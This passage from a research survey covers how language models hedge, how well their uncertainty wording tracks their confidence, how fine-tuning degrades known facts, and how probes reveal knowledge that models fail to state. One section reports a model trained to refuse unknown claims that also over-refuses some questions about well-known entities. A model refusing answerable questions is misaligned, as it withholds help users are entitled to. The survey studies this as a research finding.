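These figures combine two versions of each question, a complete one and one from which Sadi and colleagues had removed the main name or reference. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" For the complete questions alone, the reported rates imply that about 64% of hedged answers and 35% of unhedged ones were wrong. Hedging is therefore a weak signal of error even when the incomplete questions are excluded.

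The incomplete questions are still a useful test because they often omit the information a model needs to identify the entity. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, up from 39.1% on the complete questions. They hedged in only 27.3% of those wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing information or stated which person or thing the model had assumed.

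Labelling hedges is hard even for people. Sadi and colleagues measured agreement between the two raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for hedging was initially 0.498 and reached 1 only after the raters reread the definitions and labelled the answers again. The researchers also had to reclassify 247 replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer, because the raters had marked them as right or wrong.

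### Grading a hedge against the model's confidence

Counting hedges treats "almost certainly" and "I doubt it" alike. In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a finer test, which compares how sure each claim sounds (its decisiveness) with how consistently the model makes it (its intrinsic confidence). The score for a whole answer is:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

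Suppose a model gives the director, release date and composer of an obscure film, and its intrinsic confidence in these claims is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If it states all three without hedging, each has a decisiveness of 1. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.47, so the faithfulness is 0.53. Hedging the date and expressing strong doubt about the composer would close most of the average gap.

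A simple average of these scores can hide a failure to hedge if the model is usually confident. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with one claim each, and its confidence is 1 for 95 of the claims and 0.2 for the other five. If it states every claim without hedging, its average score is 0.96, although it misleads the reader on all five claims that need a hedge. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore group the answers by confidence and give each group equal weight. They call the result *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. In this example the two groups score 1 and 0.2, so the cMFG is 0.6.

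A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence can have a cMFG above 0.5. Recent papers describe 0.5 as the score of such a model, which is true of one that asserts everything without hedging. The table applies five strategies to the three claims about the film, and then to a model whose confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Strategy | Faithfulness for the three claims | cMFG with evenly spread confidence |
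|---|---|---|
| Assert everything flatly | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Hedge backwards (decisiveness = 1 − confidence) | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Hedge at random | 0.67 (on average) | 0.67 |
| Say "possibly" every time (decisiveness 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Match the wording to the confidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Yona and colleagues reported in May 2026 that leading models typically have cMFG scores between 0.5 and 0.7. The models would score higher if they attached "possibly" to every claim, but as the paper warns, uniform hedging doesn't tell the reader which claims to trust. A cMFG score is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring whether stronger wording goes with higher confidence.

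### What "probably" means to a model

Decisiveness depends on how people read a hedge. A model might use "perhaps" differently from most people but consistently, and a reader who learned how it uses the word could then still rely on its hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*. They asked the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure, so the results don't describe how models hedge without being asked to.

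For each model and task, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences that contained a given hedge. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with confidence of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, its value would be 0.7. They treated sentences with no hedge as one more category. They then checked how well these values predicted the confidence of new sentences from the same task and from other tasks.

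| Model | Average error, same task | Average error, other tasks | Spread between hedges | Agreement in ranking across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the hedges' values divided by their mean, and the last column is a rank correlation. A hedge had a fairly stable meaning within one task, but the average error for GPT-5 more than doubled across tasks. A reader who learned what its "probably" meant on one kind of question would therefore often misjudge it on another.

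Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedges barely differed from one another in confidence, so its small errors don't show that it hedges better. If every hedge has a value close to 0.9, the confidence of a new sentence is easy to predict, but a reader learns almost nothing from the choice of hedge. OpenAI and Google have since released successors to both models, so these numbers describe the leading models of 2025 and early 2026.

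Much of the consistency behind the high rank correlations came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges at all can therefore be informative, even if we can't read much into its choice between "likely" and "possibly".

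People don't read hedges as exact numbers either. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, native speakers of seven languages read answers with various hedges and gave the lowest and highest confidence that each wording suggested. The ranges averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese readers gave strongly worded answers lower values than other readers did, while Italian and Hindi readers gave the most doubtful wording higher values than the rest did. A model that translated its English hedges word for word could therefore seem more or less confident in another language.

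### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Asking a model to express its uncertainty helps only a little. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models on hedged versions of the models' own answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, the dataset behind KEEN's questions, and scored the confidence of each answer by how many of the other nine contradicted it. Another language model then rewrote the answer with a hedge to match its confidence, such as "likely" for 0.6, "possible" for 0.5 and "unlikely" for 0.25.

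This procedure needs no answer key, because the hedge depends only on how consistently the model answers. It also leaves the content of the sampled answers unchanged, so training should change only how the model words its answers. In a version that takes less compute, Eikema and colleagues added a fixed sentence, such as "It is likely", to the end of the unchanged answer. The table shows cMFG scores on PopQA questions held out from training.

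| Method | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt that asks for uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Training with the hedge added at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Training with the hedge woven into the answer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

For the largest model, the woven-in version also reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets. Training lowered that model's accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across the three sets.

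The gains are large, but the final scores are close to the 0.75 that a model could get by saying "possibly" every time, so the scores alone don't prove that the hedges follow confidence. The sample answers are more encouraging because their wording varies with the question. The trained OLMo 2 13B says it is "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else* and "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. Before training, the model named Bruce Beresford as the director of *Two of Us* without hedging. The new answer is more candid but also odd, because it gives the user a name and says the name is probably wrong, when "I don't know" might be more helpful.

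In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence. Another language model then turns those numbers into hedges that suit the reader and the kind of text, so developers can change the hedging style without retraining the first model.

The training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer earns a reward, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. The main reward is for stating confidence that matches intrinsic confidence, with further rewards for accuracy, for calibration against the truth and for following the format. The model also has to predict what share of its own confidence statements are faithful. A score *Z* measures how good that prediction is:

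*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer's faithfulness is above average for its group, the method multiplies that advantage by 1 + *Z*. When a model predicts 80% and the actual share is 50%, *Z* is 0.91, so the advantage is multiplied by 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Because even a mediocre prediction gets most of the possible increase, the method mainly puts more weight on answers that were already more faithful than the rest.

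Liu and colleagues trained on a single dataset and tested on ten tasks. They report improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, with no loss of accuracy. Human judges preferred the rewritten answers to those of the strongest rival method 96% of the time on average, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

Either kind of training could teach a shortcut. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of its confidence in the particular answer. Such a model would do fairly well on a mixed set of questions, since answers about obscure entities are less consistent on average. But it would hedge even when it knows a fact about an obscure person, and answer without hedging when it doesn't know one about a famous person. Researchers could detect this shortcut by asking many questions about the same person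 and checking whether the model hedges more on the answers that vary from sample to sample.

### Should hedges follow confidence or accuracy?

These training methods mainly aim to match hedges to the model's confidence, but readers care whether a claim is true. If a model wrongly says in all twenty samples that Obama was born in Chicago, faithful hedging requires it to say so without a hedge.

Yona and colleagues argue that a model's hedges should match its confidence, which they consider achievable because the model need only detect its own uncertainty and put it into words. Matching hedges to the truth would require the model to detect its own errors, which may be impossible when nothing in its internal state distinguishes an error from a fact. Their approach also gives hedges a clear meaning, since "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again. They call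 confident errors "honest mistakes", which developers can reduce only by giving the model more knowledge.

They also argue that hedging loses less information than refusing. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, and 60% of them are right. Refusing to give any of them loses the correct answers, while asserting them all presents the wrong 40% as fact. Hedging lets the user see all the answers and decide which to check.

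One objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may see constant hedging as a sign of incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge only the doubtful parts of an answer, such as one date or one line of code. This requires the model to hedge in the right places, which today's models do poorly.

Hedges that follow a model's confidence don't warn readers about errors the model makes consistently, so the harm to readers depends on how common those errors are. In Brzezinka's larger Polish dataset, semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, separated entities that the model mostly got wrong from those it mostly got right, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Bielik-11B and 0.78 for PLLuM-12B. Sadi and colleagues' figure of 0.56 for spontaneous hedges comes from other models and questions, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that hedges based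 on consistency would identify errors much better than the ones models now produce.

Hedges based on accuracy can also help. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) tests a system that combines a model's own knowledge with retrieved facts, some of them false. The model first writes notes on what it knows about a question, and a small network, trained on labels drawn mainly from Wikidata, predicts whether each note is true. The model then reads its notes again, each with a hedge based on that prediction, before it answers. When Pham and Tran presented every note with the same confidence instead, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell by 7.1 points for a Qwen3.5 model and 9.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

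Estimates of accuracy that are well calibrated on one kind of question may not be on another. Pham and Tran's system also has a component that estimates whether a candidate answer is correct. They trained it on facts from a database, where its estimates were well calibrated. On an outside test that used written passages, its average confidence was 0.49, but only 18% of the answers were right.

Developers can train a model to hedge according to its confidence, which needs no answer key, and then correct the wording wherever they can measure accuracy. For example, if a model's answers to medical questions are 90% consistent but only 70% accurate, it should call them "likely" instead of "very likely". Finer corrections would probably make little difference, since English readers took the average hedge to cover a range of 23 percentage points.

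## Do a model's statements about an entity survive fine-tuning and rewording?

An estimate of what a model knows applies to one version of the model, and a measurement of its hedging applies to particular prompts. Developers keep training their models, and users word the same question in many ways. Both can change what a model says about an entity, so an earlier estimate may no longer match its answers.

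### Fine-tuning a model on one entity

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Gottesman and Geva used it to check whether KEEN scores change when a model's knowledge does. For each of 20 entities from their test set, they fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about that entity. Training went through the text 100 times but adjusted less than 0.5% of the model's parameters. They then scored the target entity and 256 others with the probe they had fitted to the original model.

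On average, accuracy on questions about the target rose by 0.16 after fine-tuning, and the target's KEEN score rose by 0.18. The probe hadn't changed, so the higher KEEN scores must come from changes in the model's hidden states. But the training text also repeated the target's name hundreds of times, and familiarity with the name alone might raise the score. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on text that repeats the name without giving any facts would show how much of the increase comes from familiarity.

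The model's accuracy on the other entities fell, but the old probe's scores for them stayed about the same. Either the model had lost facts and the probe did not detect the loss, or the facts were still in the hidden states and the model had stopped using them.

### Recovering the lost answers

Gottesman and Geva tested this with *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from one point in a computation to another and checks whether the output changes. They took a copy of LLaMA2 fine-tuned on text about one man, Adil Shamoo, and selected 85 other entities on which the model's accuracy had dropped while their scores had held steady or risen. On average, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 and the score rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

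In one experiment, the researchers copied the hidden states for the entity's name from layers 20 to 23, one layer at a time, into layer 30 of the same fine-tuned model, so the information about the entity skipped most of the later layers. In the other, they copied the hidden states for every token into layer 30 of the original model, which then completed the answer. Accuracy rose by 0.24 in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second, almost returning to its level before fine-tuning.

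| Entity | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Later layers skipped | Finished by the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Deep" | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Alexander the Great | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Jaroslav Kocián | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| "Recovery" | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Gottesman and Geva conclude that the fine-tuned model still encoded the facts and that its later layers suppressed them. Patching gave more correct answers than the original model ever did, which is a reason for some caution about calling the result "recovery". A question counted as correct if copying from any of the four layers produced the right answer, so the patched models had four attempts at each question. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same number. The 85 entities also come from a single fine-tuned model, and Gottesman and Geva chose them because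 their scores hadn't fallen. The experiment therefore shows that answers can disappear while the facts remain, but not how often this happens.

### What this does to a test of hedging

Suppose the fine-tuned model becomes more cautious and hedges on 76% of questions about these 85 entities. That is the ideal share given what the model can retrieve, since it answers only 24% correctly. But it is too high given what the model encodes, since the average KEEN score of 0.49 implies that it should hedge on only 51%.

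Suppose the model still hedges on half of the questions, which would have suited its accuracy before fine-tuning. It now gets 76% of the questions wrong, so at least 26% of its answers must be wrong and unhedged, even though its rate of hedging would look about right judged by the KEEN score.

For a user, the relevant standard is what the model can retrieve, because a fact that never reaches the answer doesn't help. A developer may also care about what the model still stores, since a gap between the two suggests that the model could recover the answers without relearning the facts. Anyone testing hedging after fine-tuning should therefore question the model again instead of relying on a probe fitted to the earlier version.

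### Why learning new facts damages old ones

The drop in accuracy on other entities fits a wider pattern, which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question using ten prompts with different worked examples, and recorded its top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They used these answers to sort the questions into four categories, then fine-tuned the model only on facts from the "unknown" category and tested it on questions from all four.

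| Category | How the original model answered | Accuracy when training stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always right | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes right | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples ever right | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | Never right | 0.6% | 3.2% |

The model was slow to learn the new facts, so stopping after five to ten passes prevented most of the damage. After 50 passes, it got nearly half of the highly known questions wrong. A model fine-tuned only on highly known facts still scored 98.4% on such questions after 50 passes, so the length of training alone didn't cause the damage.

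Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well (*R*² = 0.86):

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the training facts are known and the model has fitted only those, the predicted accuracy is 40.6%. Once it has also fitted the unknown half, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

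One explanation is that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to guess, since it rewards answers the model has no basis for. Another is that the new facts overwrite old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested these explanations by teaching Qwen 2.5 1.5B the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so if it were merely learning to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar damage.

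| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning (cosine) | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of real names ("Bergadena") | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| The same with one token replaced by random characters | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| The same with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier ("Loc_fcfb46ee") | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

These results are for 10,000 new facts. With a million, the drop reached 39 points for name-like places but stayed between 0 and 4 points for random identifiers. The number of new facts therefore matters much less when the facts are about entities whose names don't resemble those the model already knows.

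Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that looks up an answer using the hidden state for a name. When the model learns a new fact, the effect on an old one is roughly

change in an answer's score = learning rate × answer term × (*k*ₙₑᵥᵥ · *k*ₒₗ𝒹)

The two *k*s are the hidden states for the new and old names, and their product is large when the names have similar representations. The answer term is positive for the answer the model is learning. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model towards placing Milan there too, while learning the same about "Loc_fcfb46ee" has a weaker effect on Milan. The formula predicts the order of the rows in the table, but not the size of each drop.

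When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. They cut the fall to about 2 points with *self-distillation*, which also penalises the model during training for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. Standard fine-tuning reduced accuracy less with ordinary instruction data than with lists of new facts. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies, the model's accuracy was 2.6 points below that of the base model.

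Fine-tuning could also stop a model from using what it has stored about a name. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first taught a small Qwen model facts about invented people, such as their university and the subject they studied. They then fine-tuned it on questions in which one kind of fact, such as the subject, was always about people new to the model. Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half for people the model had already been taught about. The model's attention to the person's name at the start of its answer also fell, and the errors were worse where attention fell further. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored that attention and greatly reduced the errors.

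This suggests how KEEN scores could stay the same while the model's answers get worse. The probe reads the hidden state at the name, so it wouldn't detect a problem in how later tokens use that information. But fine-tuning can also change the hidden state at the name. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, learning name-like places shifted the hidden states of known places about twice as far as learning random identifiers did. A probe fitted before heavy fine-tuning could therefore become unreliable, even though KEEN's probe seemed to remain reliable after light fine-tuning.

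### Fine-tuning only on what a model can recall

If unfamiliar facts encourage false answers, developers could remove them from the training examples. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the replies in a public instruction dataset into claims and wrote five questions about each. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and at most two got an answer that contradicted it. Another language model then rewrote the replies without the unknown claims, or replaced a reply with a refusal if too little was left.

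| Biographies of 500 people | Original replies | Only claims the model recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

These figures imply that unsupported claims fell by nearly 80%, from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell by half. Almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary fine-tuned model had made things up. On a second test, covering subjects such as computing and geography, the new model also refused some questions about well-known entities. So most of its new caution seems justified by what it can retrieve, but some of it is over-hedging by any standard.

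### Further training on a whole language

Training on a large amount of new text can also change how closely a familiarity signal follows an entity's fame, as it did for two of the PLLuM models. Brzezinka fitted a separate probe to each model before and after its further training on Polish. The rank correlation between familiarity scores and page views rose from 0.102 to 0.277 for the model based on Mistral-NeMo 12B, and from 0.193 to 0.359 for the one based on Llama 3.1 8B.

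The architecture and tokenizer stayed the same within each pair, so neither can explain the increase, but PLLuM also had its own instruction tuning, which may have contributed. The comparison concerns fame rather than correct answers, and results on the two can differ. PLLuM-12B answered correctly only 43% of the time about the most popular tenth of entities, and did poorly on the rest.

### Asking the same question in other words

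Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, even if its parameters stay the same. Elazar and colleagues (2021) used ParaRel, a collection of facts phrased in several ways, to show that the language models of the time often gave inconsistent answers to paraphrases. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, repeated this kind of test with 13 newer models. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question and discarded versions that stayed too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks for the same meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in 92% to 98% of cases. The models always gave their top answer, so random sampling couldn't explain differences between their answers.

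Rewording the questions hardly changed average accuracy. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time with the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. Grades on individual questions were much less stable. Depending on the model and dataset, up to 23% of questions received a different grade with the original wording than with most of the versions, and up to 47% received more than one grade across all versions.

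Rewording a question can change whether a model declines to answer, as well as whether its answer is right. Faghih and colleagues graded each SimpleQA answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For GPT-3.5, the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade on 21.8% of questions. The model was right on 9.1% of questions with the original wording and 6.8% by majority grade, so at most 15.9% of questions could have changed to or from correct. At least 5.9% must therefore have switched between incorrect and not attempted. A test that uses one wording per question can misjudge how a model handles a particular entity, even if it measures the model's overall refusal rate accurately.

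Each of these tests uses only one language. Brzezinka's comparison of Polish and English prompts covered only familiarity scores, so it doesn't show whether a model that correctly answers a question about Lewandowski in Polish would also do so in English.

### Opposing answers and false documents

Models change their answers much more often when the prompt contains a wrong answer. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 samples, so its intrinsic confidence was at the maximum. Adding misleading context reduced its accuracy on these questions to 33.8%. The model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but it switched to Jacob Palis after other speakers in the prompt agreed on Palis.

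This resembles pushback from a user, except that the model is given the opposing answers before it gives its own. When a user objects, the model has already answered, which could make it either less or more likely to adopt the opposing answer.

Xu and colleagues then asked whether knowing related facts protects an answer. For each question, they wrote about eight others on related facts, such as other parts of Viana's career, and calculated

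score = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the corresponding rates for the related questions. If the model always gets the main question right, and gets two related ones right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

Among questions the model always answered correctly on its own, pressure from other speakers reduced accuracy less for those with high scores. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points for the top 35% of questions and by 28.8 points for the bottom 35%, and the other three models showed the same pattern. This is some evidence that a model's answers are steadier when it knows more about the entities involved. However, the related facts mostly concern the answer (Viana), while a KEEN score concerns the entity in the question.

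A model's answers also depend on the content of the surrounding text. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then put a list of 100 other statements before the question and asked again. Some lists described places from fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, and others described invented places, such as Norminsk in "Jamoates". After the lists of fictional places, a typical model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before, compared with 51% to 53% after the lists of invented places.

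The statements that models abandoned often involved ambiguous names or obscure concepts. Rare concepts were a recurring theme among these statements for 15 of the 21 models. This also suggests that statements about familiar facts are more stable, but Dies and colleagues found these themes in an exploratory analysis and didn't test them directly.

Dies and colleagues also tested probes on the models' hidden states, but without showing the models the misleading list. They kept the hidden states the same, relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true, and retrained the probe. The probes seemed far more stable, with less than 8% of true statements in every subject area crossing the boundary between true and untrue. The low rate shows that relabelling does little to move that boundary, but it doesn't show that a model's internal representation of a fact withstands a misleading prompt.

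A false document can stop a model from giving an answer it otherwise knows. Pham and Tran gave two models questions the models could answer correctly on their own, along with a set of facts in which the answer was wrong. Qwen3.5 then answered correctly only 8.2% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 12.0%. Llama gave a wrong answer about 20% of the time, so it must have declined to answer in roughly two thirds of cases. When Pham and Tran had the models first write down what they knew and used those notes in the answer, accuracy rose to 67.0% for Qwen3.5 and 32.2% for Llama.

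These models clearly had knowledge that they failed to use. But changing an answer to match a document isn't always a mistake, since the document may be more recent or more accurate than the model's memory. A test of stability should also include documents that are right when the model is wrong, so that a model can't pass by ignoring every document.

### Missing knowledge or failed recall?

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats a correct answer in one wording and a wrong answer in another as a practical sign that a model may have the fact but not recall it reliably. But the correct answer could also be a guess. If a question about a footballer's position has four plausible answers, a model that picks one at random for each of five wordings has a 76% chance of being right at least once. One success among several wordings is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless the answer is hard to guess.

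Consistent answers don't prove that a model knows the facts either. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that some models gave almost the same answers to every paraphrase but often had low accuracy.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter way to separate missing knowledge from failed recall. It uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia that were chosen to be hard to guess, for example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model *encodes* a fact if it usually supplies the missing detail when shown the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It *knows* the fact only if it usually answers four separate questions correctly without that text. Two of the questions are about where Oasis played its first gig and two are about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, each worded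 differently.

By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they answered immediately. Most of their errors therefore came from failed recall. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, encoded only 15% of the facts, so its errors mostly reflect missing knowledge. An unstable answer can therefore indicate failed recall in a large model but missing knowledge in a small one.

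The study also gives the most direct evidence that answers about well-known subjects are steadier. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. It could answer all four questions for 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from obscure ones. The Wikipedia text may have helped the model infer some answers, so these numbers could overstate how many obscure facts it had stored.

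Calderon and colleagues found no significant overall difference between questions phrased like Wikipedia and more natural ones. This is compatible with Faghih and colleagues' findings, because questions that a model gets right only in one wording can cancel out those it gets right only in the other when overall performance is compared. The direction of the question mattered more, with GPT-5 recalling 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order. On multiple-choice questions, models did about as well or better in the reversed direction, so they seem to have stored the connection but had trouble recalling it.

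Letting a model reason before it answers helps to distinguish facts it can't recall from facts it never encoded. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall immediately, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. If a model gives a fact only after reasoning, it had therefore probably encoded that fact. It may also have encoded facts it never gives, since even the best models failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts with reasoning.

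## Can a model hold an answer that it does not give?

Patching and reasoning can recover answers that a model had failed to give, so the model may have stored more than a wrong answer or an "I don't know" suggests. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this. It defines a model as having *hidden knowledge* when the model's internal computations separate right answers from wrong ones better than its output probabilities do.

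### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

One reply is a poor test of knowledge, because a model may narrowly prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore score many candidate answers to the same question and count how often a correct one beats an incorrect one:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

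Suppose we ask a model where Barack Obama was born, and it gives "Honolulu" a score of 0.50, "Chicago" 0.30, "Honolulu, Hawaii" 0.15, "New York" 0.04 and "Los Angeles" 0.01. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives six pairs. "Honolulu" scores higher than all three incorrect answers, while "Honolulu, Hawaii" scores higher than "New York" and "Los Angeles" but lower than "Chicago". The model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its knowledge of this fact is 0.83. If "Honolulu" and "Chicago" swapped scores, its knowledge would fall only to 0.67, even though the highest-scoring answer would then be wrong.

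The full definition averages this share over all wordings of the question. It resembles AUROC but only compares answers to the same question. This rules out one shortcut that affects other probes. Familiarity with Obama's name is the same for every candidate answer, so it can't by itself rank Honolulu above Chicago.

### External and internal scores

The result depends on where the scores come from. *External* scores use only the model's output probabilities, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three of them. The simplest is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

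answer probability = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Longer answers tend to get lower products, so the second score corrects for length by taking the *n*th root. For the third, usually called P(True), the researchers ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct and record the probability that it answers yes.

The *internal* score comes from a linear probe. It reads the model's hidden state after the question and a proposed answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Hidden knowledge is the margin by which the probe's average result exceeds that of the best external score.

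The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Answer probability | Corrected for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
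| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By the probe's ranking, Gemma knows this fact perfectly. But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, and it puts "Volvo" only just ahead of "BMW Group". A probe can therefore rank the answers perfectly without giving any of them a high chance of being correct.

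### A thousand attempts at each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. These facts are hard to guess and usually have one clear answer. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the true answer if it was missing, and had another language model judge whether each answer was correct. They checked 1,080 of these judgments by hand and estimated that more than 99% of all judgments were right.

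The probe's ranking was better than every external one for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it measured 40% more knowledge than the best external score (0.70 is 40% more than 0.50, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and Llama's gap would have been much larger without it.

The most surprising cases are correct answers that a model never produced. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the true answer to these samples, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one of them, so a user would almost never see it.

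This limits how much a probe can improve a model's answers. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sample that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%. If the true answer had always been among the samples, the same method would have reached 32.0%.

### What the probe may have learned

A probe learns from labelled answers, so it could supply knowledge that the model lacks. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no person asked about in training was an answer in the test, or vice versa. They trained the probe almost entirely on questions the model could answer, pairing a correct answer from the model with a wrong one sampled from it. Otherwise the probe might have learned to recognise which questions the model can answer, rather than which answers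 are right.

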